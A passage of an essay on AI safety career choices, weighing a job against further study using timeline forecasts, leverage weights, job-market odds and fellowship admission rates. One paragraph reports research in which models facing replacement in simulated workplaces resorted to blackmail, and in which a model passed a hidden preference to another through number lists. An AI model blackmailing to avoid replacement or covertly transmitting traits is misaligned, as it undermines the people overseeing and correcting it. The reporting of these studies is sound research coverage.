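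If she starts at once, her working years up to 2036 cover 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance. If she studies first, they cover only 45 points, but at 1.4 times the impact, which is worth 63. The degree is therefore the better choice, and the break-even multiplier falls to 60/45, or 1.33. The 40 points after 2036 don't affect the comparison, because by then both plans are worth the same.

Levin says the degree comes out ahead because the following years are more important than 2027 and 2028. Each of the next two four-year periods does carry more points in total than those two years, but fewer per year (6.25 and then 5, compared with 7.5). The degree does better mainly because the years from 2034 to 2036, which the calculation based on the median date left out, now count for about 15 points.

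### Adjusting for leverage

Levin adjusts Greenblatt's shares for leverage, which is how much one person can do about a decision, as distinct from how important it is. He thinks early work has more leverage because fewer people will be working on the problem and its targets will be clearer. He gives work in 2029–2036 a weight of 1, earlier work a weight of 3 and later work a weight of one third. He then multiplies Greenblatt's shares by these weights and rescales them to add up to 100%. He calls the result the *Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage* (DIAL) distribution: 44% before 2029, 24% in 2029–2032, 19% in 2033–2036 and 13% later.

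Starting work at once covers 87 points up to 2036. Studying first covers 43 points, which are worth only about 60 at 1.4 times the impact, so the degree is much worse than starting at once. It would have to about double her impact to break even.

| How Levin scores the degree | Start at once | Study first | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date, end of 2033 | 7 years | 5 × 1.4 = 7 | 1.4 |
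| Distribution of arrival dates | Barely loses | Barely wins | Just under 1.4 |
| Importance of decisions | 60 | 45 × 1.4 = 63 | 1.33 |
| Importance adjusted for leverage | 87 | 43 × 1.4 = 60 | About 2.0 |

Levin says he probably won't return to his own master's after a four-year leave of absence, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. He points out that a master's is a fairly flexible investment, since it remains useful if the most important decisions come in 2029 or later. Research designed for a distant date is riskier, because it also requires guessing what AI and the world will look like by then.

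### How much depends on the factor of three

Let k be the leverage of work before 2029 divided by the leverage of work in 2029–2036. Starting at once is then worth 15k + 45, and studying first is worth 45M, where M is how many times more useful the degree makes her. Setting these equal gives:

M = 1 + k/3

A 40% gain therefore justifies the degree only if k is below 1.2. Levin's value of 3 is two and a half times that limit, but he took it from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He says it is quite possibly totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for a higher figure about as good as those for a lower one.

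The 40% is an assumption. It is high if the degree adds only ordinary progress, since two years of ordinary progress raise earnings by about 10% for someone in her twenties. A 10% gain would justify the degree only if k were below 0.3, meaning early work had less than a third of the leverage of later work. If the degree leads to a kind of job she couldn't otherwise get, 40% may be far too low. A degree that doubled her impact would break even at exactly Levin's leverage.

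The right value of k also depends on what she works on. MacAskill and Taylor estimate for Forethought that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. If Levin's figure of 3 measures only how much a person can reduce the risk, adjusting for this lowers it to between 2.0 and 2.3, and the multiplier to about 1.7 or 1.8. A 40% gain would still be too small.

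Her inexperience could make the two plans tie. Levin assumes she is as useful in her first two years at work as in later ones, but a beginner who spends much of that time learning benefits less from the early leverage. If she is only 40% as useful in 2027 and 2028 as she would later be in the same job, a k of 3 has the effect of 1.2, which is low enough for the plans to tie. They would also tie if she instead did 60% as much useful work as a full-time worker while studying.

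Other assumptions favour the job. Levin credits each year's work only to decisions made in the same period, but research and trusted relationships built in 2027 may still help in 2031. If each decision depends on all the work she has done by then, the work she does by starting early counts in every later period too. Using Greenblatt's shares up to 2036, the degree would then need a multiplier of about 1.6 instead of 1.33, even with no adjustment for leverage.

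The 2036 cut-off may understate the degree's value. If the 40% gain were permanent, the break-even multiplier would fall to 1.18 counting importance alone and to 1.77 counting leverage as well. The degree would then win more clearly on the first measure but still lose on the second.

### What happens when the forecasts move

Not long before Levin used his figures, Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, 2026). He had seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the systems could easily check their own work. They still showed poor judgment on less clearly defined research. He described his guesses as unstable and said that simply thinking more had moved him back towards later dates within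 the past week.

The forecasts changed again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every forecaster in their group at the AI Futures Project now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance of it before 2029. The group was responding to an estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. The estimate came from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

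In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new dates moved in the right direction but still put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that forecasts like these are based on tidy benchmark tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

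For the graduate, the dispute is about how to divide the importance between the two years she would spend studying and the eight years after them. If a share p falls before 2029 and a share s falls in 2029–2036, the formula becomes M = 1 + k × p/s. The middle row below uses Greenblatt's shares. The other two rows use invented shares for someone who expects slower or faster progress.

| Importance before 2029 | Importance in 2029–2036 | M if k = 1 | M if k = 3 | A 40% gain pays if k is below |
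|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1.13 | 1.38 | 3.2 |
| 15% | 45% | 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 30% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Someone who agrees with Naam could fully accept Levin's view of leverage and still narrowly favor taking the degree, while someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project might reject the degree even without considering leverage. A person's forecast matters most to this choice when it places a large share of the important decisions during the two years of the degree. Moving those decisions from 2031 to 2035 doesn't change the calculation, because they would have graduated before either date.

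Mowshowitz recommends a stricter test, under which a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. The master's fails this test because it takes too long. But a plan that fails in one scenario can still be the better choice if it does much better in the others, especially when many other people are preparing for different dates.

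### A student's calculation that favours investing

A first-year university student reached the opposite conclusion from Levin in a 2026 post, *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*. The student compares a "sprint", which means studying machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment research as soon as possible, with staying at university to build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. Short and medium timelines are equally likely in the example. Sprinting does 5 units of good on short timelines and 2 on medium ones, while investing does nothing on short timelines and 50 units on medium ones:

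- Sprint: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5
- Invest: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

The student would have to be about 91% sure of short timelines before sprinting became the better plan, and the student thinks nobody should be that confident about something so uncertain. Nearly all the strength of this argument for investing comes from the value of 50 assigned to investing on medium timelines. If that value is V instead, sprinting is better once the probability of short timelines exceeds (V − 2)/(V + 3).

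| Payoff from investing on medium timelines | Sprinting wins if short timelines are more likely than |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 2.8 | 14% |

Many people who expect AI to advance quickly could be 62% confident of short timelines without being reckless. The 2.8 in the last row is 40% more than the sprinter's 2, in line with Levin's assumption.

The student says the numbers are made up and tells readers to substitute their own. Still, a payoff of 50 means investing makes a person 25 times as useful as sprinting would in the same circumstances. Someone who reaches a senior government post might manage that, but most people who set out for one don't get there. If one investor in five achieved 50 and the others only 2.8, the average payoff would be about 12, and sprinting would be the better choice above 67%.

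Part of the 50 also seems to come from building up the field, which is useful work that a student can start while still at university. The example assumes that someone who has spent years doing research is worth only 2 on medium timelines, because she has used up her savings without acquiring deep foundations. But many people learn a great deal by doing research. If she and the investor were both worth 10 by then, investing couldn't be the better choice at any probability above zero.

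A reader who works with analytical people outside AI objected that the student paid too little attention to personal fit. The reader had noticed that the people who achieved most felt drawn to their field and hadn't chosen it by calculation. This is anecdotal, but it is a reason to expect the payoff from the same training to vary a lot between people. Someone who has to force herself through a machine learning course should estimate a lower payoff than a classmate who reads the papers for fun.

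### The inputs that decide the answer

The student's calculation is Levin's formula with different numbers. Sprinting is worth 5 on short timelines and 2 on medium ones, so k is 2.5, close to Levin's 3. The two kinds of timeline are equally likely, so p/s is 1, compared with a third in Levin's example. The break-even multiplier is therefore 1 + 2.5 × 1 = 3.5, higher than Levin's 2.0.

So the student's assumptions about dates and leverage are less favorable to training than Levin's. Training comes out ahead in the student's example only because it brings a gain of 25 times, compared with 1.4 times in Levin's. Swapping the two gains would reverse both conclusions.

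The graduate should therefore put most of her effort into estimating the gain from the degree, because she can find some evidence about it, whereas she can't measure k and experts keep revising their forecasts. She could ask the think tank what its junior researchers were doing two years after they joined, and compare that with the first jobs of recent graduates of the master's. If both groups end up in similar posts, the gain is probably well below 40%, and she should take the job on any of Levin's four measures. If the master's regularly leads to posts that the think tank's researchers can't get, her gain could be above 2, and the degree could be the better choice even with the leverage that Levin gives to early work.

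## How much useful work a newcomer can do now

Levin's comparison counts the graduate's work at the think tank as fully useful from her first day. That would be realistic for few new graduates, because it assumes that she has an offer, that nobody else would have done the job nearly as well, and that her colleagues lose nothing by teaching her.

### Applicants and vacancies

AI safety employers rarely publish how many applicants they turn down, though some mention it when they reject someone. Prometheus, a pseudonymous job-seeker, reports in *Prometheus's Shortform* that rejection emails usually give a figure of 400 to 700 applications per job. An average application would then have a 0.14% to 0.25% chance of success. This is one person's experience, and the jobs may have been unusually popular.

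These odds are very low, but about normal for the wider job market. The *Talent Intelligence Report* (2026) from Gem, which sells recruiting software, finds that 0.5% of all applications end in a hire, with 0.2% in engineering and 0.1% in data science. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026) reports that the payroll company Deel hired 2,900 people from 1.3 million applications last year, or about 0.2%.

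A person's chance of getting a job is much better than the chance that any one application succeeds, because people apply for many jobs. The 2025 count put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, so growth of 25% a year would create roughly 275 jobs. If each job drew 500 applications and each job-seeker applied for 20 jobs, about 6,900 people would be competing and 4% of them would succeed. If they each applied for 50 jobs, only 2,750 people would be competing and 10% would succeed. Nobody seems to know which number of applications per person is closer to the truth.

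Many applicants also have little chance from the start. The programmer Willison (2026) published a description of applications that a language model clearly helped to write, with links to AI-generated portfolios full of AI-generated projects. A serious applicant has better odds than average, though she may struggle to get noticed among the rest. Gem found that in engineering and data science, employers were eight times as likely to hire candidates they had approached as those who had applied. Recruiters approach people who already look suitable, which must explain part of that gap.

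Interest in the field seems to be growing faster than the number of jobs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to the training programme MATS rose roughly 20-fold over three years. Someone at MATS elsewhere gave a lower figure of 80% a year, or about sixfold over three years, which is still far faster than the field's own growth.

### Why employers turn good people away

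In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed. They were most short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need very little help.

When a bad hire could do serious harm, employers want to judge an applicant's ability from having worked with them, or from the word of a trusted colleague who has. Interviewees valued this evidence above credentials, job interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

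Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave a similar explanation in a February 2026 comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. He said that applicants with great credentials often lack the particular skills a role requires, or enough knowledge of AI safety. He added that a problem can need more people even when the organisations working on it have no capacity to manage them. METR, for example, has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, according to Qureshi's summary of the Todd interview.

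The skills that employers say they can't find vary with the work:

| Kind of work | What employers say is scarce | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Judgment about which questions are promising, how large a project should be and what to do first | MATS |
| Engineering | Finding one's way around a large codebase, coordinating with other teams | MATS |
| Governance | Policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government | MATS |
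| Running organisations | Management, hiring, accounting | 80,000 Hours |

Most of these skills are hard to learn alone. Many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and interviewees thought reading could teach only part of this. Building safety measures into products at the leading AI companies requires senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. The companies mostly fill those jobs from their existing staff.

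The MATS findings are impressions from conversations rather than a count of vacancies. MATS chose the organisations itself, spoke to fewer people in governance, and has training researchers as its main work. The author told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up. Still, a training programme has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for its own graduates to find work, so its account of the supervision shortage is fairly credible.

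### What a hire adds

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if the graduate takes the job and what happens if she doesn't. Suppose her first year of work would be worth 100 points and the runner-up's would be worth 85. Their supervisor's work is worth 300 points a year, and supervising either newcomer would take 15% of the supervisor's time, so 45 points of that work would be lost.

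If the think tank would otherwise hire the runner-up, the graduate adds only 15 points. The supervisor's time doesn't affect this figure, because the runner-up would have used just as much. If the job would otherwise stay empty, she adds 100 − 45, or 55 points.

People who think this reasoning is too pessimistic usually reply that employers this selective sometimes hire nobody, so a person who meets the standard may not be displacing anyone. They also point out that the runner-up may take another job in the field, and that the runner-up's work there is partly a result of the other person having taken the first job.

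Suppose there is a 20% chance that the job would have stayed empty. If it wouldn't have, there is a 40% chance that the runner-up finds other work on AI risk that adds 40 points, after allowing for supervision and for anyone he displaces in turn. Her expected contribution is then:

0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × (15 + 0.4 × 40) = 36 points

That is a little over a third of what her work appears to be worth. The figure would be lower if she needed more help. In a job that would otherwise be unfilled, she'd add nothing if she took up a third of her supervisor's time. Some of that time is an investment, however, because a junior who learns to work alone can eventually supervise others, and the field lacks supervisors more than anything else.

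Supervision costs can change the result of Levin's comparison between a degree and a job. The two plans are equally good if the graduate is only 40% as useful in her first two years in the job as she would be later in the same job. In a post that would otherwise stay empty, she adds 55 points at first. If she later does 140 points of work without supervision, her early years are worth 39% as much as her later ones, so the plans are about equal.

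Competition for jobs strengthens the case for training, because a graduate's contribution depends on how much better she is than the runner-up. Suppose her work would be worth 100 points and the runner-up's 85. If training raises hers to 130, her work improves by only 30%, but her advantage over him triples, from 15 points to 45. She may not get the full increase, because better training would lead her to apply for better jobs, where the runner-up would be better too.

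### Ngo's case for starting elsewhere

In 2019, Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, made the best-known argument against rushing into the field. He was writing for effective altruists in general, and advised most of them to spend at least their first few years building career capital, usually outside the movement's own organisations.

He started from the claim that a person's early work is worth much less than her later work. A new graduate costs money and takes up her supervisor's time, so he guessed that she might need six months to two years before the good she did outweighed both. He called this guess very uninformed. He also thought that in many cases she could plausibly be more than ten times as valuable in the same role after some years elsewhere, though he was very uncertain about this too.

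He then argued that other employers are better places to improve. Most of the best mentors work outside the movement, and the most important skills, such as leading a team, transfer well. An outside job brings contacts the movement doesn't already have and leaves a person freer to take risks, since success in that job isn't her main goal. When she applies later, employers have a record to judge her by and don't need to teach her as much.

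Ngo accepted that direct work teaches exactly the right skills and that like-minded colleagues help people stay committed. He also thought that people who were an excellent fit and learned very fast should start at once.

The premise about supervision has held up best. Ngo suspected in 2019 that supervisors were in short supply, and MATS heard almost exactly the same thing in 2025. The shortage may be worse now that so many more people are applying. Ngo also correctly predicted that the number of jobs would keep growing.

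His claim about transferable skills is now only partly true. It holds for someone who wants to build safety measures at an AI company, since companies want experienced engineers, and for someone who learns how government works by working in it. It is weaker for research, because a recommendation from a known safety researcher counts for more than one from a professor. Five years in an unrelated field could leave a candidate more skilled but without the evidence employers trust most, and perhaps without the knowledge of AI safety that Barnes says applicants need.

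The biggest change is the time available. Someone who took Ngo's advice in 2019 could have spent five years on a strong outside team and applied in 2024 as the kind of experienced candidate employers say they can't find. If the graduate starts the same plan now, she will finish in 2031, after Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. On his forecast, a tenfold gain would still justify that delay, but a twofold gain might not. Ngo offered no data on how often people achieve the tenfold gain.

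Spending one or two years outside the field is much easier to defend, particularly in a legislator's office or on a good engineering team. The graduate gains experience that MATS found scarce, at the stage when their direct work would have added least.

### The job search as a gamble

Even someone who has decided to start now may have to spend months looking for a job. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* sets out a model of when that is worthwhile. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She is thinking of taking up to six months off to apply for AI safety jobs. The model has six variables:

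- p is the chance that any one application succeeds.
- r is the number of suitable openings that appear each year.
- Δ is how much better each year in the new job would be than a year in her old one, counting her pay, her donations and the impact of her work in dollars.
- c is the yearly cost of searching, mostly lost income.
- ρ is her discount rate, which is roughly 1 divided by the number of years she thinks she has before AGI.
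- ℓ is the longest she is prepared to search, in years.

While she is searching, she gets jobs at an average rate of rp a year. Each job is worth Δ a year from then on, which is Δ/ρ after discounting. A year of searching therefore brings an expected gain of rpΔ/ρ and costs c. She breaks even when these are equal, so the lowest acceptable chance per application is:

p* = cρ ÷ (rΔ)

The length of the search, ℓ, doesn't appear because each month of searching is the same gamble as the last. A longer search increases the expected gain or loss but doesn't turn a gain into a loss or vice versa.

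In the essay, a failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000, so c is $50,000 a year. The table compares her with a recent graduate who gives up only $10,000 a year. For both of them, it uses invented figures of 24 suitable openings a year and a Δ of $25,000.

| Searcher | Years until AGI | Break-even chance per application | Chance of a job within six months at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2.8% | 28% |
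| Alice | 10 | 0.8% | 10% |
| Graduate | 3 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Graduate | 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

So a search can be a reasonable bet even if it will probably fail. With three years left, Alice should accept a 72% chance of getting nothing, but each of her applications would need to be more than ten times as likely to succeed as the average one Prometheus describes. Each of the graduate's applications would need two to four times the average chance of success if she expects AGI in three years, and about the average chance if she expects it in ten.

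The essay's author expects the problem to be milder for people early in their careers because they have less to give up. That is true, but they probably also have a lower chance of success (p), since employers want people who can already work alone. A student can get round the problem by applying before she finishes her course. She then gives up almost nothing by trying (c is close to zero), so almost any chance of success is enough to justify applying.

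In this model, shorter timelines make it harder to justify the effort of finding a job, because the job may matter for only three years. Someone who believes that work in the next three years has much higher leverage should use a higher Δ, which could cancel the effect of the shorter timeline.

The model treats each application as independent, but the author admits this is optimistic, because someone unsuited to one job is probably unsuited to similar ones. Rejections are therefore evidence about p. After 15 rejections without an interview, the graduate should lower her estimate of p, and might do better to apply for different jobs or get some experience first.

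The essay also covers what happens if everyone reasons like Alice. When the number of jobs is fixed, each extra applicant means one more failed search, but employers may find someone better than the weakest person they would otherwise have hired. A large pool is worth having if a few applicants would be vastly more useful than the rest, because it is more likely to contain one of them. If applicants are fairly similar, the field soon loses more from failed searches, including donations that people stop making, than it gains from better hires.

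Nobody has measured which of these is true of AI safety, and careers advisers rarely give people the figures needed to estimate p. The model also assumes that employers can always identify the best applicants. Since they can't, some of the benefit of a larger pool is lost.

### Getting in within three months

Todd is much more optimistic about how quickly people can start. He told 80,000 Hours that newcomers could very possibly get into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months, even with no background in AI. Qureshi's summary of the interview sets out Todd's plan and recommends a three-month guide by Matt Beard, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours.

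The two plans are very similar. A newcomer starts with a reading list and an introductory course, which Beard thinks should take a few dozen hours. She finds out what she is good at through projects that take a weekend or a few evenings. She talks to people at organisations she might join, and Todd suggests asking them what she should do in the next three months to become the best candidate. Meanwhile, she applies widely and publishes something that shows what she can do.

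Beard has advised hundreds of people and thinks many backgrounds are suitable if a person is efficient and driven. He also says some people will first need a year in an ordinary job, such as software engineering or work for a member of Congress, so his view is closer to Ngo's than a reader would guess from the three-month figure.

Some people start working on AI risk within months. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, a former engineer describes expecting in 2023 to need several years of preparation, but getting a job in AI policy three months after leaving software. By January 2024 the former engineer was organising high-level international work on AI. Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team after six weeks of study. But both already had valuable skills when they started, and the former engineer warns that the story may not apply to anyone else.

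Jess Whittlestone took a longer route. According to Todd, she studied philosophy at Oxford, looked into several other careers and worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI ethics and policy. She later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her policy experience came from outside AI, much as Ngo would have recommended.

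All of these people succeeded, and people who succeed are more likely to write about it or have others write about them. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a rare account of failure, by a software developer with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford. It tells readers to look for a good survey of people who have tried instead of relying on single stories.

Beard's evidence has the same weakness. He says that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed his steps. Suppose 1,000 people follow them and 50 get jobs. All 50 followed the steps, but so did the 950 who failed. The advice may well raise a person's chances, since most of it requires little and matches what employers say they want, but it doesn't give the graduate an estimate of those chances.

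Newcomers can also be useful without getting a job. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* suggests finding a problem that needs attention and offering to help with it for free. It argues that organisations that want to get things done are unlikely to refuse a volunteer with a record of being reliable and sensible. Because a volunteer displaces no other candidate, her contribution is everything she produces, less the time she takes from others. But she needs enough savings to live on, and she needs someone to check her work, which is what organisations have least time for. The essay recommends the EA Hotel, which gives people free or cheap room and board while they do this kind of work.

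Employers could also make the search less wasteful. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggests that organisations recruit jointly or share a list of candidates who have passed their tests. MATS's interviewees proposed four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Either change would help capable newcomers whom nobody in the field knows yet.

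### Junior jobs as AI improves

A graduate who can't find direct work may also have trouble getting the ordinary first job that Ngo recommends. Willison reports that far fewer internships than usual were open to American students in the summer of 2026, because companies had cut their hiring plans and teams had less capacity to coach interns. AI could have caused both changes, but companies also cut hiring for ordinary financial reasons, so the shortage alone doesn't show that AI is replacing beginners.

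A falling success rate for applications is even weaker evidence. Deel expects applications to nearly double this year, which would nearly halve the success rate even if it hired the same number of people.

The MATS interviews suggest one way AI could reduce demand for juniors in particular. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI, but junior engineers often accept it, and someone later has to rewrite it. AI tools therefore make experienced engineers much more productive while making beginners' work less dependable. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who have good research judgment or can direct AI systems.

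Technical organisations now mostly want what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Iterator work is the most natural first job for a technical newcomer. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experiments. Few people can do a Connector's work straight from university.

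Todd is less worried about employment as a whole. In the interview he pointed to American radiologists, whose numbers have grown even though AI reads images well, because they spend only about a third of their time on images. But radiologists are experts with years of training, so their example is weak evidence about whether hospitals, or AI safety teams, will keep hiring people who have yet to learn the job.

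This makes the think tank's offer more valuable to the graduate than it looks in Levin's figures. If she finishes a master's in December 2028, she will be looking for a first job about a year into the period when employers expect to want fewer beginners. If she takes the job instead, by then she could have two years' experience and a supervisor whose recommendation other employers trust. Policy jobs may be less affected than technical ones, since interviewees expected people skills to matter more as AI improves. But if her alternative to the degree is an open-ended job search, she has much less to lose by studying, especially if she keeps applying for jobs during the degree.

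## Paths that combine work and training

Most of the options open to newcomers mix work and training more than the graduate's two offers do. A taught master's leaves little time for useful work, but a doctoral student can publish research that AI companies later use, and a junior analyst learns her trade by writing memos that officials read. Because they do useful work while they train, they give up much less of it than the figures for a full-time course suggest.

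The break-even multiplier can take account of this. Call the total value of starting work at once 1, and let b be the share of it that comes from the years she would spend in training. Let a be the overlap, the fraction of that early work she still does while training. She then produces ab during training and M(1 − b) afterwards, and she breaks even when these add up to 1:

M = (1 − ab) ÷ (1 − b)

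Levin compares a policy job with a two-year master's for someone early in her career. After he adjusts for leverage, the two years of the degree account for about half of her potential impact (b ≈ 0.5). If she does no useful work while studying, the degree has to double her later impact to match the job. If she does half as much useful work as she would in the job, the degree only has to raise her later impact by 50%. The 40% gain that Levin assumes is enough if she does more than 60% as much.

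| Share of value in the training years | No overlap | Half | Four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The gain needed to justify training falls in proportion to overlap, so someone who keeps four-fifths of her output while training needs only a fifth of the improvement she would need if she produced nothing. Overlap is measured against what she would produce as a beginner rather than what her supervisor produces. If she would do 50 points of work a year in her first job and 30 as a doctoral student, her overlap is 60%.

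A job that combines work and training may teach someone less than full-time training would. Suppose a course would make her 1.8 times as useful but allow no other work, while a fellowship of the same length would make her 1.4 times as useful and let her keep 70% of her output. If half the value of her work without training would come from the training period, the course is worth 0.9 times that total value and the fellowship 1.05 times. If a fifth would come from that period, the course is worth 1.44 times the total and the fellowship 1.26 times. The course is better whenever the training period accounts for less than about 36% of the total.

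### Whether a PhD is a delay

Lawsen's calculation that a six-year delay needs a multiplier of about 2.2 came from a post about PhDs, but he thought it badly wrong to treat a PhD as a six-year delay. He compared a PhD to an entry-level research job. He argued that Alex Turner's doctoral thesis on alignment was useful work in its own right, and he singled out a paper that Collin Burns produced in only the second year of his PhD.

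Those two students are unusually successful, and an average student's overlap is probably lower. Even so, an overlap of one half would cut Lawsen's 2.2 to 1.6 and, on Kokotajlo's forecast, the multiplier for six years from 2.7 to 1.85.

The timing of the useful work also matters. Lawsen noted that American programmes often begin with a year or two of classes, which fall in the years when her work would count for most. At a discount rate of 15% a year, between the earlier totals of 11.5% and 22.5%, a six-year PhD with 10% overlap for two years and 70% for the next four needs a multiplier of 1.8. A four-year PhD with no classes and 70% overlap throughout needs only 1.25. Shorter programmes of this kind are common in Europe, but many require a master's first, which brings back some of the delay.

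Lawsen's second argument was that some careers require a PhD, or nearly do. Someone who skips the degree has to pursue a different career instead of starting the same one six years sooner, and she would still spend the first couple of years learning the basics. The two paths may differ greatly in value for reasons unrelated to timelines.

University professorships require a PhD, but most jobs in AI safety don't. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, doesn't believe that AI safety research requires one, and Anthropic doesn't require one for its fellowship. Whether policy jobs require one is less clear. Someone who searched European think tanks found that nearly 60% of their researchers had a PhD, with a higher share in senior posts. Another person replied that this meant almost half didn't. Lawsen thought it was a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether you can go straight into the job you want.

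He gave most weight to personal fit, meaning how well a student suits a particular PhD. Supervisors differ in how much direction and support they give, and research groups differ in how closely people work together. Princeton CITP's *Why PhD experiences are so variable* likewise says that some people have the best years of their lives during a PhD while others regret starting, and that academic rankings don't show which departments treat people well. It advises people to value a PhD for itself and, if possible, to arrange at the start the option of leaving with a master's after about two years.

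Someone whose aim is impact might reasonably put up with a dull PhD to get an important job, so valuing the PhD only for itself seems too strict. But a student who dislikes doing research will probably also dislike the research job that follows and be worse at it, so her enjoyment is evidence about M.

One commenter accepted Lawsen's points about fit but rejected his conclusion, arguing that if timelines have shortened, fewer people should do PhDs, and those who do should be a better fit than before. Lawsen replied that fit affects a PhD's value far more than timelines do, so the decision still doesn't depend much on timelines. He also doubted that the community should work out how many PhDs it needs and allocate people accordingly.

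Lawsen and the commenter are partly answering different questions. If the gain from a PhD were spread evenly across students, from none (M = 1) to fourfold (M = 4), raising the bar from 1.6 to 1.85 would cut the share who should do one from 80% to about 72%. Most students would still get the same answer, as Lawsen says, but the commenter would be right that some near the bar should now decline. A student who is already unsure about her supervisor or topic is likely to be one of them.

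### Studying frontier models at a university

Lawsen also conceded to the sceptics that if timelines are short, something like today's methods will probably lead to AGI, and that the most advanced models are harder to study in a university than in a company. In 2026, some research is still harder to do in a university, but for the rest the difference is much smaller.

A student can't examine a model that a company hasn't released, or test a safety measure inside a product that millions of people use. Employers told MATS that putting safety research into products means reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and that nobody outside the leading companies can study this.

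Much other work needs no special access. Anthropic says its fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, which let outside programs use a company's models. More than 80% of the fellows in one early cohort produced papers. In one fellowship project, researchers put 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where models turned to harmful behaviour such as blackmail when they faced replacement. In another, fellows found that a model could pass a preference for owls to a second model through lists of numbers. A doctoral student could run experiments like these if she could pay for them.

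Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, and MATS offers up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks. Over a four-year PhD, Anthropic's monthly budget would add up to $720,000. A PhD applicant should therefore ask a research group what it can spend on computing and which models it uses, because the answers will vary too much between groups for a general statement about universities to be reliable.

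Working outside the companies has an advantage too. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, observes that most promising research agendas began elsewhere and reached the companies later. Its most recent example is AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered. It also calls a PhD an unusually good place to develop research judgment, because students have so much freedom. Employers expect this judgment to become more valuable, so a PhD that teaches it may stay useful for longer than one that mainly teaches a student to run experiments.

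### Fellowships and their admission rates

A fellowship pays a newcomer to do supervised work for a limited time. In the 12-week MATS programme, fellows spend the first weeks choosing a project with a mentor and the rest working on it (MATS, 2026). About 75% continue for another 6 to 12 months with much less supervision. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months.

Policy fellowships vary more in length. Fellows on the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* at GovAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI governance, produce a report, an article or something similar. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lasts three months and offers projects from bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* at IAPS, a policy institute, also lasts three months and pays $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows. Horizon, an American programme, funds people to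 work full-time for one to two years in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

A short fellowship only has to improve a fellow's later work slightly to be worth the delay. At a discount rate of 15%, a three-month fellowship with no useful output must make that work 4% more valuable, and one with half the normal output must make it 2% more valuable. The time spent applying, the mentor's time and the months a fellow may spend looking for work afterwards are bigger drawbacks than the delay.

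MATS is the only one of these programmes for which applicant totals are easy to find. In an unsigned admissions analysis, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, an admission rate of 5.4%. MATS's *Summer 2026* confirms the number of places. For the previous summer, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 applications and its *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows, equal to 6.7% of applications. These odds are poor, but 20 to 40 times better than those Prometheus reported for a single job application.

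The same totals suggest that interest in the field has grown more slowly than the reports of a 20-fold rise in three years imply. Applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort (summer 2024) to 2,210 for the tenth (summer 2026), or about 37% a year.

A rejection is limited evidence about an applicant's ability. In the three cohorts that MATS examined, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in how mentors later rated fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. However, mentors rated only the applicants who were admitted, so applications probably predict more across the whole pool than these figures suggest.

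### What alumni outcomes measure

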